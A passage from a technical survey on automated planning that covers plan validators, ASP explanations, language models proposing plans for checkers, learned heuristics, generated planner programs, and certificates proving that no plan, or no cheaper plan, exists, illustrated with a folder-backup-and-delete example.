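Suppose a faulty solver returns the second sequence but adds that checked(a) was already true after step 1 and stayed true. The constraint no longer applies. Every rule of the program is also satisfied, since a rule of the form "if check(a) occurs, then checked(a) is true" still holds when checked(a) is true and check(a) hasn't occurred. A checker that tested only whether S satisfies the rules would therefore accept the answer. Comparing S with the smallest set catches the fault, because no rule derives checked(a) at that time.

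This procedure takes the ground program as given, so it doesn't catch mistakes in grounding. If the task also exists in PDDL, a simpler and more independent check is to extract the actions from the answer set, put them in order, and give them to a PDDL validator. The validator will reject an invalid plan even if both the grounder and the solver are wrong.

### Why is this step here?

A valid plan may still contain steps that its user doesn't want, so people need to be able to ask about it. Causal links answer the simplest question. A causal link connects a step that makes a fact true with a later step, or the goal, that needs it:

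start —free→ copy(a) —copied(a)→ check(a) —checked(a)→ delete(a) —gone(a)→ goal

A validator can record these links as it runs by noting which step last made each fluent true. If a user asks why the plan includes check(a), the answer is that delete(a) requires checked(a) and the goal requires gone(a).

Missing links can also reveal unnecessary steps. When each folder has its own slot and the goal is gone(a), a valid six-step plan also deletes b. The links from copy(b) and check(b) lead to delete(b) and end there, because neither the goal nor any later step requires gone(b). A program could flag these three steps before an agent deletes b.

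However, causal links cover only preconditions and goals. Suppose the safety rule is a sometime-before constraint, and `delete` has no precondition. Then check(a) has no link to the goal, so a tool that removes unlinked steps would remove the safety check. The shortened plan must therefore go back to a validator that also tests constraints. VAL covers these constraints, according to King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*.

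### Why not another way?

People often want to know why a plan doesn't do what they expected. To answer, we can add the expected behaviour to the task as a constraint, plan again and compare the results. Suppose each folder has its own slot, the goal is to delete both folders, and the planner has returned a six-step plan that starts with `a`.

| Question | Added constraint | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
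| Why not skip the check of a? | check(a) never occurs | No plan | The rules require it |
| Why not check each copy twice? | Two checks per folder | Eight steps | It takes two more steps |
| Why not copy b first? | copied(b) before copied(a) | Six steps | The order was arbitrary |

In ASP, the first constraint is the single line `:- occurs(check(a),T).`

A timeout, or a missing answer set at one horizon, doesn't show that an alternative plan is impossible. If the planner doesn't guarantee a lowest-cost plan, an alternative may look worse than it is because the planner found a poor version of it. The question may also be ambiguous. "Why not copy b first?" could mean before `a` or before everything else, and these are different constraints.

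### Why is this fact true?

In ASP, a fact's derivation can serve as its explanation. The system s(CASP) starts from a question and works backwards through the rules, much as Prolog does. It doesn't ground the program first, and it returns only the part of an answer set needed to answer the question, along with a justification.

Take the risky default from the section on ASP, `may_delete(F) :- folder(F), not in_use(F).` For folder b, the justification amounts to this:

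```
may_delete(b), because
    folder(b) is a fact, and
    there is no proof of in_use(b)
```

The last line is the useful one, because it tells a reader that the permission rests on a missing record.

In *VECSR*, Tudor, Arias and Gupta (2025) used s(CASP) to plan household tasks in a simulated apartment and justify the steps. Describing the apartment took nearly 3,000 lines of facts. At first, even the simplest tasks took over three minutes, and more complicated ones took days. To get close to real time, they removed facts about other rooms, rules that the question didn't depend on, and objects that the task didn't need. This pruning is reasonable for a task like brushing teeth, but an agent that manages files might remove a seemingly irrelevant fact that makes a deletion unsafe.

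Tudor and colleagues also write that every finite plan is correct "by definition", because they define each task by its final state. This means only that the plan is correct according to their description of the task.

The tool xclingo explains the answer sets that clingo finds. The programmer attaches a sentence to a rule, such as "the agent checked the copy of F", and xclingo prints these sentences as a tree that follows the derivation. The tree shows the facts that had to be present for a rule to apply, but omits those that had to be absent. s(CASP) is therefore better for explaining the risky default, where the problem is an absent fact.

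There is little evidence that such explanations help people. Tudor and colleagues measured correctness, generalisation and running time, but not whether the justifications helped anyone understand or correct a plan. Howey and colleagues describe a cycle in which human planners revise a plan using VAL's advice, but don't compare people with and without the advice. A useful experiment would be to give reviewers a domain file that lacks the precondition of `delete` and test whether explanations of its plans help them notice the omission.

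## Letting a learned system propose plans for a checker to accept or reject

A validator applies the same test to every plan, wherever the plan came from. People can therefore ask a language model for a plan directly, without a planner, and rely on the validator to catch mistakes:

1. The language model receives the task and proposes a plan.
2. The validator checks the plan against the planning model.
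3. If the plan is valid, the loop ends.
4. If not, the language model receives the error message and tries again, up to a fixed number of tries.

For the folder task, the first proposal might be copy(a), then delete(a). The validator would report that checked(a) is false at step 2, and the next proposal would probably include the check.

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed this loop in 2024 under the name LLM-Modulo. They argued that language models can't plan by themselves but can supply ideas for reliable programs to test. The evidence at the time supported them. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that early language models did barely better than chance on standard planning tasks, failed completely when the names of actions and objects were meaningless, and couldn't reliably check their own plans. The best language models now plan far better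 but still make mistakes, so there is reason to keep an external checker.

### What more tries can achieve

If the validator is sound, every accepted plan is valid for the planning model, even if the proposals are random. With an unreliable checker, the chance of accepting an invalid plan grows with each try. Suppose the checker is another language model that wrongly accepts 2% of invalid plans, independently each time. For a task with no solution, the chance that it accepts a plan within 50 tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Long loops also tend to expose gaps in the planning model. If `delete` lacks the precondition that requires a check first, a proposal that skips the check will eventually pass.

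The loop is not complete, because a language model, unlike a planner's search, doesn't work through all the reachable states. It may propose the same wrong plan ten times and never propose the right one. If the loop runs out of tries, a valid plan may still exist.

Retrying after a rejected plan can help less than a language model's average success rate suggests. If each try had a 40% chance of being valid and the tries were independent, at least one of five would succeed with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. But 40% is usually an average over tasks of different difficulty. If the model succeeds 75% of the time on half of the tasks and 5% of the time on the other half, the average is still 40%, but five tries solve only 61% of the tasks, because most of the extra tries go to tasks it rarely solves. Tries on the same task can also fail for the same reason, such as a misread rule, and a rejected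 plan left in the prompt may lead the model to propose a similar one.

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, on 102 tasks from Blocksworld, where the goal is to rearrange stacks of blocks. The model had three minutes per task and started afresh after each invalid plan, without an error message. It solved 65 tasks, leaving more than a third unsolved. The median number of tries was 2 on solved tasks and 15 on unsolved ones. If every try had a 30% chance of success on every task, which would roughly fit the median of 2, only about one task in 200 would remain unsolved after 15 tries.

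### Feedback after every action

Göbel and colleagues also tested a more interactive setup, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose one action at a time in a PDDL simulator, which returned the new state. The model could request a list of applicable actions, or start over if it seemed to be stuck. This version solved 68 tasks, three more than before, and used 5.7 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) per solved task. With only one run per task, a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

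They attribute this to the simulator, which confirms that an action was possible but not that it was useful. In the folder task, an agent that wants to delete `a` could start with `copy(b)`. The simulator would report success, even though the agent has used up the only backup slot and can no longer reach its goal. They suggest including an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal in the feedback. That would help a lot here, because the max heuristic gives this state an infinite value.

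Fast Downward solved 87 of the same 102 tasks within three minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved five of the remaining 15 with one method or the other. Running the planner alongside both methods and keeping the first plan that a validator accepts would have solved 92 tasks.

### Frontier language models on new tasks

Claude Haiku 4.5 was a budget choice. The best evidence on stronger language models comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so that the language models couldn't have memorised the solutions. Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had a single attempt and no tools. A plan counted only if VAL accepted it. The planners used for comparison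 ran for up to 30 minutes per task on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory.

The table shows how many tasks were solved by Scorpion Maidu, the best of the planners, and by two of the language models. For the last column, every name in the PDDL files was replaced with a random string.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
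| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting patterns) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

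These results overturn the claim that language models can't plan, though it was a fair description of older models. On the same 360 tasks, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. The new tasks are also much harder than those behind the original claim. PlanBench, which many of the early studies used, has Blocksworld tasks with at most five blocks, while the new ones have up to 477. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

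The totals don't show how much the results varied between domains. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the end, and each spanner works only once. Many heuristics ignore what actions make false, so they treat one spanner as enough for every nut, and the search discovers the mistake only when the worker can't go back. Picking up every spanner on the way always works, so a language model only has to find that simple recipe. Rovers and Sokoban have no such recipe, and the planner did much better on them. Running both Scorpion Maidu and Gemini 3.1 Pro on every task would have solved at least 279 tasks, which is the sum of the better result in each domain.

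The planners usually found their plans within seconds on a single core. Language models need large clusters of GPUs, and DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in energy and time at several orders of magnitude. They also tested only whether plans were valid, not whether they were optimal, which a language model doesn't guarantee.

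Newer language models have probably moved further ahead, but few studies have tested them as planners under equally strict conditions. In the study by La Malfa and colleagues described earlier, Gemini-3-flash alone came close to a perfect score on PlanBench, so that benchmark can no longer distinguish between strong language models. The older view of language models as weak planners persists in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), which cites a finding that frontier language models solve fewer than 3% of standard PDDL benchmarks.

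### How much the names matter

Renaming predicates doesn't affect a planner, but it can affect a language model. With random names, GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved tasks to 152, and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. Debnath and colleagues renamed the predicates of Blocksworld in stages, leaving the tasks otherwise unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the usual names to 40.0% when every predicate had a new one. The language model attempted every task, but as more predicates were renamed, more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions.

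*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* takes such drops to confirm that recent progress rests on knowledge of the world and not on symbolic search. That is too strong for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost only 14 of its 245 tasks when the names were disguised. Recognising the disguised domains does not seem to explain why it lost so few. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the other four, which it never recognised. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks, so meaningful names seem to reduce the work this model has to do but not to be the source of its ability.

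The effect of names complicates another common proposal, sending easy tasks to a language model and hard ones to a planner. Debnath and colleagues found that the additive heuristic ranks tasks by the length of their shortest plans with a correlation of 0.93, much better than a neural network they had built for the purpose. But plan length doesn't predict how unfamiliar names will affect a language model's performance. The program that divides up the tasks therefore needs a record of how that particular model has done on similar tasks.

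### Agents that act before they have a plan

An agent may start acting before it has a complete plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compares planning in advance (offline) with planning while acting (online). The 50 tasks were described in English, and the matching PDDL files were kept hidden and used only to check each action. Offline, the language model wrote a complete plan. Online, an agent could inspect the state or take an action, and an action with a false precondition ended the run. In the folder task, calling delete(a) before check(a) would end the run.

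The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which were far behind the best models available when it appeared in October 2026. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is older than GPT-4.1, which solved 20 tasks in the comparison above, while GPT-5 solved 205. The study deliberately used these models because the prompting techniques it tested were designed for language models without built-in reasoning. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the comparison between offline and online use of the same language model is still informative.

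At best, GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when planning offline and 40% when acting online. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an online agent with enough calls to the environment can always do at least as well as an offline one, because it can read the description, work out a full plan and then carry it out. The agents had enough calls but committed to one action at a time instead. They inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised it, and 84% of their failures were actions with a false precondition.

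Adding a critic, a second call to the same language model to review each action, hardly changed this. The share of runs on solvable tasks that ended in a false precondition fell only from 67% to 66%, while the share that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% to 15%. The critic had only the same history as the agent. The study recommends a validator that blocks impossible actions before they happen. For tasks like these, where nothing is uncertain, the agent could also submit its whole plan to the validator before taking the first step.

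### When the task is impossible

Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the language models recognised this in only 32 of 360 runs (8.9%). In the other runs, they usually attempted a plan. More than half of the correct offline answers came from a single task, in which a robot could never pick anything up.

When they did call a task unsolvable, they were nearly always right, with one false alarm in 1,440 runs on solvable tasks. But in the simulator study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up on six tasks as unsolvable, and it had found valid plans for four of them when writing complete plans. An agent should not treat such a verdict as proof. Proving that a task is unsolvable requires the methods in the next section.

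Recognising an impossible task may require a different ability from choosing a possible action. Checking whether the agent can delete `a` now involves only one state, but checking whether both folders could ever be gone involves every state the agent can reach. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested small open language models from three families on 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Larger models and longer reasoning helped with questions about single actions and their results, but hardly helped with questions about what is reachable or what every plan must include. The models were also allowed to keep written lists of visited states and dead ends, but seven of the eight that could use this setup showed no overall gain. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for frontier systems.

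### Other places for a learned component

A learned system can propose a whole plan, sketch part of one, guide a search, write a planner, or choose actions as the agent goes along. These uses differ mainly in what a mistake by the system can damage.

| Learned component | Possible damage | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | Slow search; a plan that costs too much; a missed plan | None needed for validity |
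| Code that computes the next state or tests the goal | Invalid plans | Validate against the original PDDL |
| Planner program for one domain | Invalid or missing plans | Validate each plan, or prove the program correct |
| Plan sketch | A missed plan; a wrong goal | Keep the original goal as a constraint |
| Neural policy | A forbidden action | Verify the policy over all relevant states |

*Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) mainly recommends using a language model once to build a planner for a family of tasks, rather than calling it for every task. People can test the resulting code and run it with little compute. Earlier systems called a language model at each step of a search to work out the next state or decide whether the goal held. These calls were so slow that developers had to restrict how far the search could go, and the search lost both soundness and completeness.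 Generated code is much faster, but it can also be wrong. If it lets `delete` run without a check, the search will return invalid plans, so a validator must still check every plan against the PDDL files.

### Learned heuristics

A wrong heuristic can't make a plan invalid, but it can lead the planner to return a worse plan or none. Suppose the agent can copy `a` to a local disk at cost 1 or to a remote server at cost 5, and checking and deleting cost 1 each. The best plan costs 3. If a learned heuristic estimates the remaining cost after the local copy at 10 instead of 2, A* ranks that state at 11 and the state after the remote copy at 7. It returns the remote plan, which is valid but costs 7. If the heuristic gives both states an infinite value, the planner finds no plan.

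In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write heuristics good enough to make a real search unnecessary. They aimed for a "direct" heuristic, meaning that some action lowers the heuristic's estimate in the starting state and in every state reached through such actions, until the goal is reached. Hill climbing, which moves to a state with a lower estimate at each step, then never gets stuck.

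In the folder task, a heuristic might count the folders without a copy. It starts at 2, and copying either folder lowers it to 1. After copy(b), the only action that looks useful is check(b), which leaves the estimate at 1, so hill climbing stops. A program can detect this and send the language model the state {copied(b)}, along with the estimates for that state and its successors. A better heuristic counts how many of copied(a), checked(a) and gone(a) are still false. It falls from 3 to 0 along the correct plan, and copy(b) doesn't lower it.

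This feedback greatly reduced the amount of testing needed. Over three runs in each of ten domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 3.4 attempts to write a heuristic that passed on all the training tasks. An earlier method generated 25 heuristics per domain and kept the one that solved the most tasks. Testing took about 11 minutes per domain, compared with 206 processor-hours for the earlier method.

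The heuristics also remained direct on virtually all of the larger test tasks, but there is no proof for those tasks. Even on training tasks, the checker counted a heuristic as correct if it found no counterexample within 30 seconds. Best-first search is therefore a sensible fallback. It always continues from the state with the lowest estimate and keeps the others for later. Like A*, it can miss a plan only if the heuristic wrongly gives a state an infinite value. That is a risk here because the system's feedback includes advice to give dead ends an infinite value, and the language model may apply that value too widely.

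### Planner programs written once

In many domains, a short program can solve every task. For instance, if each folder has its own backup slot, the program can go through the folders in the goal and copy, check and delete each one. Once written, it runs without search or a language model.

*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o write such programs in Python and improve them over ten generations. In each generation, a validator checked the plans that the programs produced for a few training tasks. The programs with the shortest plans were kept, and GPT-4o combined and modified the best ones. The final programs solved all 30 test tasks in each of eight domains, taking 0.49 seconds per task on average. Writing each program cost $1.82 on average.

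GenePlan's programs produced plans almost as short as those Fast Downward found with 30 minutes per task. On a scale where 1 stands for the shortest plan that any tested method found and 0 for no plan, GenePlan averaged 0.91 and Fast Downward 0.93. GenePlan takes about eleven minutes to write a program, so it saves time only when there are enough tasks to solve, from two in one domain to 355 in another. It produced no working program in any of the eight domains when Murray and colleagues replaced the names with generic ones like `action1`. It also failed on Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the task unsolvable and no simple strategy is known.

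Passing 30 tests doesn't show that a program works on every task. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, therefore had GPT-5.6-Sol write both a planner program and a proof in Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs. A converter first translates the PDDL domain into Lean. People supply the constraints that tasks in the domain satisfy, and GPT-5.6-Sol then has to prove this theorem:

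if a task satisfies the constraints, the program returns a valid plan for it

Lean's kernel, a small program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects the language model's output, so the model doesn't have to be trusted. This approach succeeded in 12 of 13 benchmark domains. Earlier automatic proofs covered only simple cases, such as deliveries with a single vehicle.

The theorem's usefulness depends on its constraints. For the folder program, one constraint would be that every folder has its own slot. Without it, the theorem is false and Lean would accept no proof, because no program can delete two folders with a single slot. But if the constraints accidentally contradict each other, no task satisfies them and the theorem is trivially true. Checking whether a few real tasks meet the constraints would reveal this.

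### Plan sketches completed by a solver

A language model often gets the main steps of a plan right but leaves out small ones, such as plugging in a washing machine before turning it on. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Efficiency of Answer Set Planning with Rough Solutions*, use clingo to fill the gaps. Their system, CLMASP, takes a sketch from a language model, replaces unknown words with the closest known actions or objects, and asks for a plan that contains the steps of the sketch in order. For the sketch copy(a), delete(a), we can add these lines to the folder program:

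```
done(1,T) :- occurs(copy(a),T).
done(2,T) :- occurs(delete(a),T), done(1,S), S < T.
finished  :- done(2,T).
:- not finished.
```

At horizon 3, clingo inserts the missing check(a) between the two steps.

CLMASP also makes grounding smaller by omitting objects unconnected to the sketch. Omitting an object could remove a constraint that forbids the plan, so Lin and colleagues give a strict test to ensure that every answer set of the smaller program extends to one of the full program. Some answer sets of the full program may have no counterpart in the smaller one, so some plans may be lost.

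They tested the system on 269 household tasks in a simulated home with up to 300 objects. With GPT-4o, the share of plans the simulator could carry out rose from 12% to 87%, but the plans met only 42% of the goal conditions. Clingo took over two hours on the full program, but with both techniques it averaged 4 to 11 seconds, depending on the language model.

One reason is that the sketch replaces the goal. The program printed in the paper switches off the rule that the clothes must be clean, so clingo checks only that the agent has found and washed them. This would be dangerous for the folder agent. If the language model wrongly sketched `copy(b), delete(b)`, clingo would add a check and return an executable plan that deletes the wrong folder. Keeping the constraint `:- not holds(gone(a),n).` prevents this. A wrong sketch then leads to no answer set, and the program can try again without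 the sketch, which would take some extra time.

### Neural policies

A neural policy is a network that takes the current state and returns the next action. It reacts quickly and doesn't need to plan ahead, but it produces no plan to read. If the starting state is known and every action has one outcome, a plan is easy to get by running the policy in a simulator and recording its actions, which a validator can then check. A single simulated run isn't enough if the agent must react to unpredictable events, because the policy has to be safe in every state it might reach.

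For small tasks, a program can check every state. A computer can run a small network on the million or so reachable states of ten folders with a slot each, but twenty folders have about 1.1 trillion. From 2022, Marcel Vinzent, Jörg Hoffmann and others developed policy predicate abstraction for larger tasks. It groups states and checks each group as a whole. One group might contain all the states in which `a` has a copy but no check. A solver then determines whether the network would choose delete(a) in any of them. If no path through the groups leads from a starting state to a forbidden one, the policy is safe.

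If there is such a path, the policy may still be safe, because the steps of the path may belong to different states in the same group. The program then has to divide the groups more finely and try again. The problems the solver has to solve also become harder as the network grows, so this approach suits small networks and not large language models. A policy that never does anything would also pass the test, so showing that the policy eventually deletes the folder requires a separate proof.

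## Proving that no plan exists or that no plan is cheaper

Sometimes people hope that a planner will find no plan. If no sequence of actions can reach a state in which folder `a` is gone and its copy is unchecked, the rules prevent that outcome whatever actions a language model might propose. The claim that a plan is the cheapest has the same form, because it means that no plan with a lower cost exists.

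Unlike a plan, a "no plan" answer contains no steps that a validator could check, and language models usually fail to notice that a task is impossible. The harm from a wrong answer depends on the question. Someone who wants to delete `a` misses a plan, but if the question is whether the agent could ever delete `a` unchecked, a wrong "no plan" makes a dangerous domain file look safe. Security analyses often depend on answers of this kind, such as "no attack exists" (Philipp 2026, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*).

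### An invariant for the two folders

An invariant is a property that is true at the start and that every action preserves, so it is true in every reachable state. If no goal state has the property, no plan exists. For the task with two folders, one backup slot and the goal of deleting both folders, the following three conditions together form an invariant:

1. If the slot is free, no folder is copied.
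2. At most one folder is copied.
3. If a folder is checked or gone, it is also copied.

At the start only `free` is true, so all three conditions hold. The table shows that each action preserves them.

| Action | What must be true before it | Why the conditions hold after it |
|---|---|---|
| copy(f) | The slot is free, so no folder is copied, checked or gone | Only f is copied, and the slot is full |
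| check(f) | f is copied | The only change is that a copied folder is now checked |
| delete(f) | f is checked, and therefore copied | The only change is that a copied folder is now gone |

In a goal state both folders are gone, so by condition 3 both are copied, but condition 2 rules that out. Therefore no plan of any length can delete both folders. The proof doesn't depend on the number of folders, so it also shows that an agent with ten thousand folders and one slot can never delete two of them.

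The conditions hold in ten of the 128 conceivable states, but the agent can reach only seven states, all among those ten. One of the other three is the state in which `a` is copied and gone but not checked. Including unreachable states doesn't invalidate the proof as long as none of them is a goal state.

Finding an invariant is harder than checking one. "The two folders are never both gone" is true in every reachable state, but the actions don't preserve it from every state where it holds. If `a` were gone and `b` were checked, delete(b) would break it. Condition 2 has the same problem on its own, because copying `b` would break it if `a` were copied and the slot were still free. Someone therefore has to find the right combination of conditions. A language model could suggest one without having to be trusted, because the combination can be checked by going through the actions.

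The safety rule is simpler because it needs no extra conditions. "If f is gone, f is checked" is true at the start, only `delete` makes gone(f) true, and no action makes checked(f) false. If a colleague adds the `wipe` action without its precondition, the proof fails at `wipe`. It would also fail at an `edit` action that applies to deleted folders, because `edit` would make checked(f) false while gone(f) stayed true.

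### When "no answer set" means "no plan"

The folder program in ASP lets the agent do nothing at a step, so an empty result at horizon n rules out every plan of up to n steps. If the program required an action at every step, the result would rule out only plans of exactly n steps. In both cases, a longer plan might still exist.

To conclude that there is no plan at all, we need a horizon that is certain to be long enough. One step fewer than the number of states is always enough, as in the earlier test of the safety rule, but the better we know which states are possible, the shorter the horizon can be:

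| What we count | Two folders, one slot | Ten folders, one slot |
|---|---|---|
| All conceivable states | 128 states, horizon 127 | 2³¹ states, horizon over two billion |
| States that satisfy the invariant | 10 states, horizon 9 | 42 states, horizon 41 |
| Reachable states | 7 states, horizon 6 | 31 states, horizon 30 |

Clingo can easily handle two folders at horizon 127, but no computer could ground a program with two billion steps. The invariant makes the larger task manageable, even for questions that can't be answered from the invariant alone.

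Counting states can still give a far longer horizon than necessary. If each of ten folders has its own slot, the agent can reach over a million states, but a horizon of 30 is enough. No fluent in that task ever changes back, so each of the 30 actions can change something only once, and a shortest plan contains no actions that change nothing. But this argument fails if someone adds an action that changes a fluent back, such as `restore`. Clingo reports "unsatisfiable" whether or not the horizon was long enough, so people should record why they chose that horizon and reconsider it whenever the domain changes.

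### Certificates that no plan exists

The annual SAT competition has for years required solvers to provide a certificate when they report that a formula is unsatisfiable. Planners began to get similar certificates in 2017 and 2018, when Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert introduced two kinds for showing that a planning task is unsolvable.

The basic certificate that no plan exists is an invariant, a set of states that contains the starting state but no goal state and that no action leads out of. The later version is a proof system that builds the argument in small steps, each showing that the agent can't reach the goal from certain states. According to *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025), the two kinds together cover very diverse planning algorithms.

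The size of a certificate depends on how it describes the states. Suppose there are ten folders and nine slots, and the goal is to delete every folder. The agent can reach about 59 million states, so a list would be enormous. But one inequality covers the essential point:

(number of copied folders) + (number of free slots) ≤ 9

Copying fills one free slot and adds at most one copied folder, so the sum of free slots and copied folders never rises. Deleting all ten folders would require ten copied folders.

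No format can make every certificate short unless NP equals PSPACE. Unsolvability is PSPACE-complete, and it would also be in NP if every unsolvable task had a certificate of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time. Wang and Abdulaziz note that, in practice, certificates grow exponentially unless people design the format very carefully. They cite the work of Eriksson and colleagues as a case where certificates can stay short for large classes of tasks.

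### Certificates that no plan is cheaper

Dold and colleagues certify the cost of a plan by extending invariants to pairs of a state and the cost c of reaching it. To prove that no plan costs less than B, a certificate contains an invariant and proofs of three lemmas:

- **Initial state lemma:** the invariant holds for the starting state at cost 0.
- **Inductivity lemma:** if it holds before an action, it holds afterwards, with the action's cost added to c.
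- **Goal lemma:** it doesn't hold for any goal state at a cost below B.

If the goal is gone(a) and each action costs 1, this invariant proves that no plan costs less than 3:

- if copied(a) is true, then c ≥ 1
- if checked(a) is true, then c ≥ 2
- if gone(a) is true, then c ≥ 3

All three fluents are false at the start, so the initial state lemma holds. The inductivity lemma holds for check(a) because this action requires copied(a), so c was at least 1 before it and is at least 2 afterwards. The other actions work the same way, and the last line gives the goal lemma. A validator separately confirms that copy(a), check(a), delete(a) is valid and costs 3, so this plan is optimal. An invariant that does not involve cost and excludes every goal state, like the one for the single slot, proves that no plan exists.

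The certificates consist of pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1. They are well suited to counting and to adding up costs. For the impossible goal of deleting both folders, the goal lemma follows from these constraints:

- gone(a) ≤ copied(a)
- gone(b) ≤ copied(b)
- copied(a) + copied(b) ≤ 1

Adding these constraints gives gone(a) + gone(b) ≤ 1, but the goal requires this sum to be 2. VeriPB, a general-purpose proof checker, can verify steps like this. It has no planning-specific code, so a separate program has to ensure that the constraints describe the original task correctly.

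Dold and colleagues show how A* can produce most of the proof during its search. Each state that A* expands becomes part of the invariant, together with the cost of reaching it. For each state that A* generates but does not expand, the heuristic must supply a proof that any plan through that state would cost at least B. In the folder task, A* discards `{copied(b)}` because the heuristic's estimate for it is infinite. The proof is another small invariant, namely that `free`, `copied(a)`, `checked(a)` and `gone(a)` are all false. Each action that could make one of the last three true requires another of the four to be true already, and no action makes `free` true.

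Dold and colleagues work out the details for the max heuristic and for pattern databases, which store exact distances in a simplified task that keeps only some of the fluents. An approach from 2023 had difficulty with pattern databases because they are computed backwards from the goal. Dold and colleagues expect their format to cover most other heuristics, but leave that for future work.

*Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) contains an Isabelle proof that the format is sound, so a valid certificate for B guarantees that every plan costs at least B. According to the release page, *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, language models formalised the paper. Traytel guided Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash through the part up to the soundness theorem, and Claude Fable 5 did the rest with little help. Isabelle's kernel checks the proofs,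 so readers only have to check that the definitions match the paper.

### What writing and checking proofs costs

Dold and colleagues prove that writing the certificate slows A* by at most a constant factor, but they report no running times. Studies of other optimisation solvers that write VeriPB proofs give an idea of the overhead. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) tested a solver for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many of a formula's constraints as possible. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) tested a solver that splits an optimisation problem into two parts and alternates between them.

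| | MaxSAT solver | Hitting-set solver |
|---|---|---|
| Median extra time for writing proofs | 19% | 10.7% |
| Slowest tenth of problems | More than 4.61 times as long | At least twice as long |
| Effect on problems solved | 6 of 701 lost | 741 instead of 746 |

In the hitting-set study, the median checking time was almost six times the solving time, and VeriPB could check only 712 of the proofs within ten hours. Le Berre, Myreen and colleagues have since presented a more efficient toolchain that combines VeriPB with the formally verified checker CakePB, so checking is likely to become faster. Even a slow check is acceptable for an agent's safety rule, because developers need to run it only when the rules or the set of folders change.

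The hitting-set study also shows why the proofs are worth the time. Gurobi, a widely used commercial optimiser, wrongly reported a result as optimal nine times, across four problems. Exact SCIP, a version of the SCIP optimiser that avoids rounding errors, gave four wrong results.

### Proving a heuristic correct once per domain

Each lower-bound certificate covers a single task. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) instead had GPT-5.6 Sol write a heuristic for a whole domain and a Lean proof that the heuristic is admissible. Any plan A* finds in that domain with this heuristic is optimal. The proof must show that the heuristic is consistent and that its estimate is 0 in every goal state. Along any plan, the estimate then falls by at most the cost of each action and ends at 0, so it can't have started above the plan's total cost.

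For the goal gone(a), the heuristic from the previous section counts how many of copied(a), checked(a) and gone(a) are false. Each action makes at most one of them true, so it lowers the estimate by at most 1. In a reachable goal state, all three are true and the estimate is 0. But in the unreachable state where only gone(a) is true, the estimate is 2 even though the goal already holds. LeanPlan therefore only requires the proof to cover reachable states.

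The proof may also depend on how a task begins. If `a` is already gone at the start and nobody copied it, the folder heuristic overestimates. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore also writes a list of checks on the objects, starting state and goal, and LeanPlan does not use the heuristic if a task fails any of them. This happened in 3 of 1,170 test tasks. The checks also revealed an error in a competition benchmark, where the initial state listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it.

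With five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 348 of the 1,170 tasks, and Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 272. Much of the difference came from the Spanner domain, where LeanPlan solved 72 tasks and Scorpion solved 30. Scorpion did better in four of the ten competition domains. Writing a heuristic and its proof took about 70 minutes and cost $17.30 per domain on average. Without a useful heuristic, LeanPlan's search took about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion's, so making the planner's code provable did not slow it down much.

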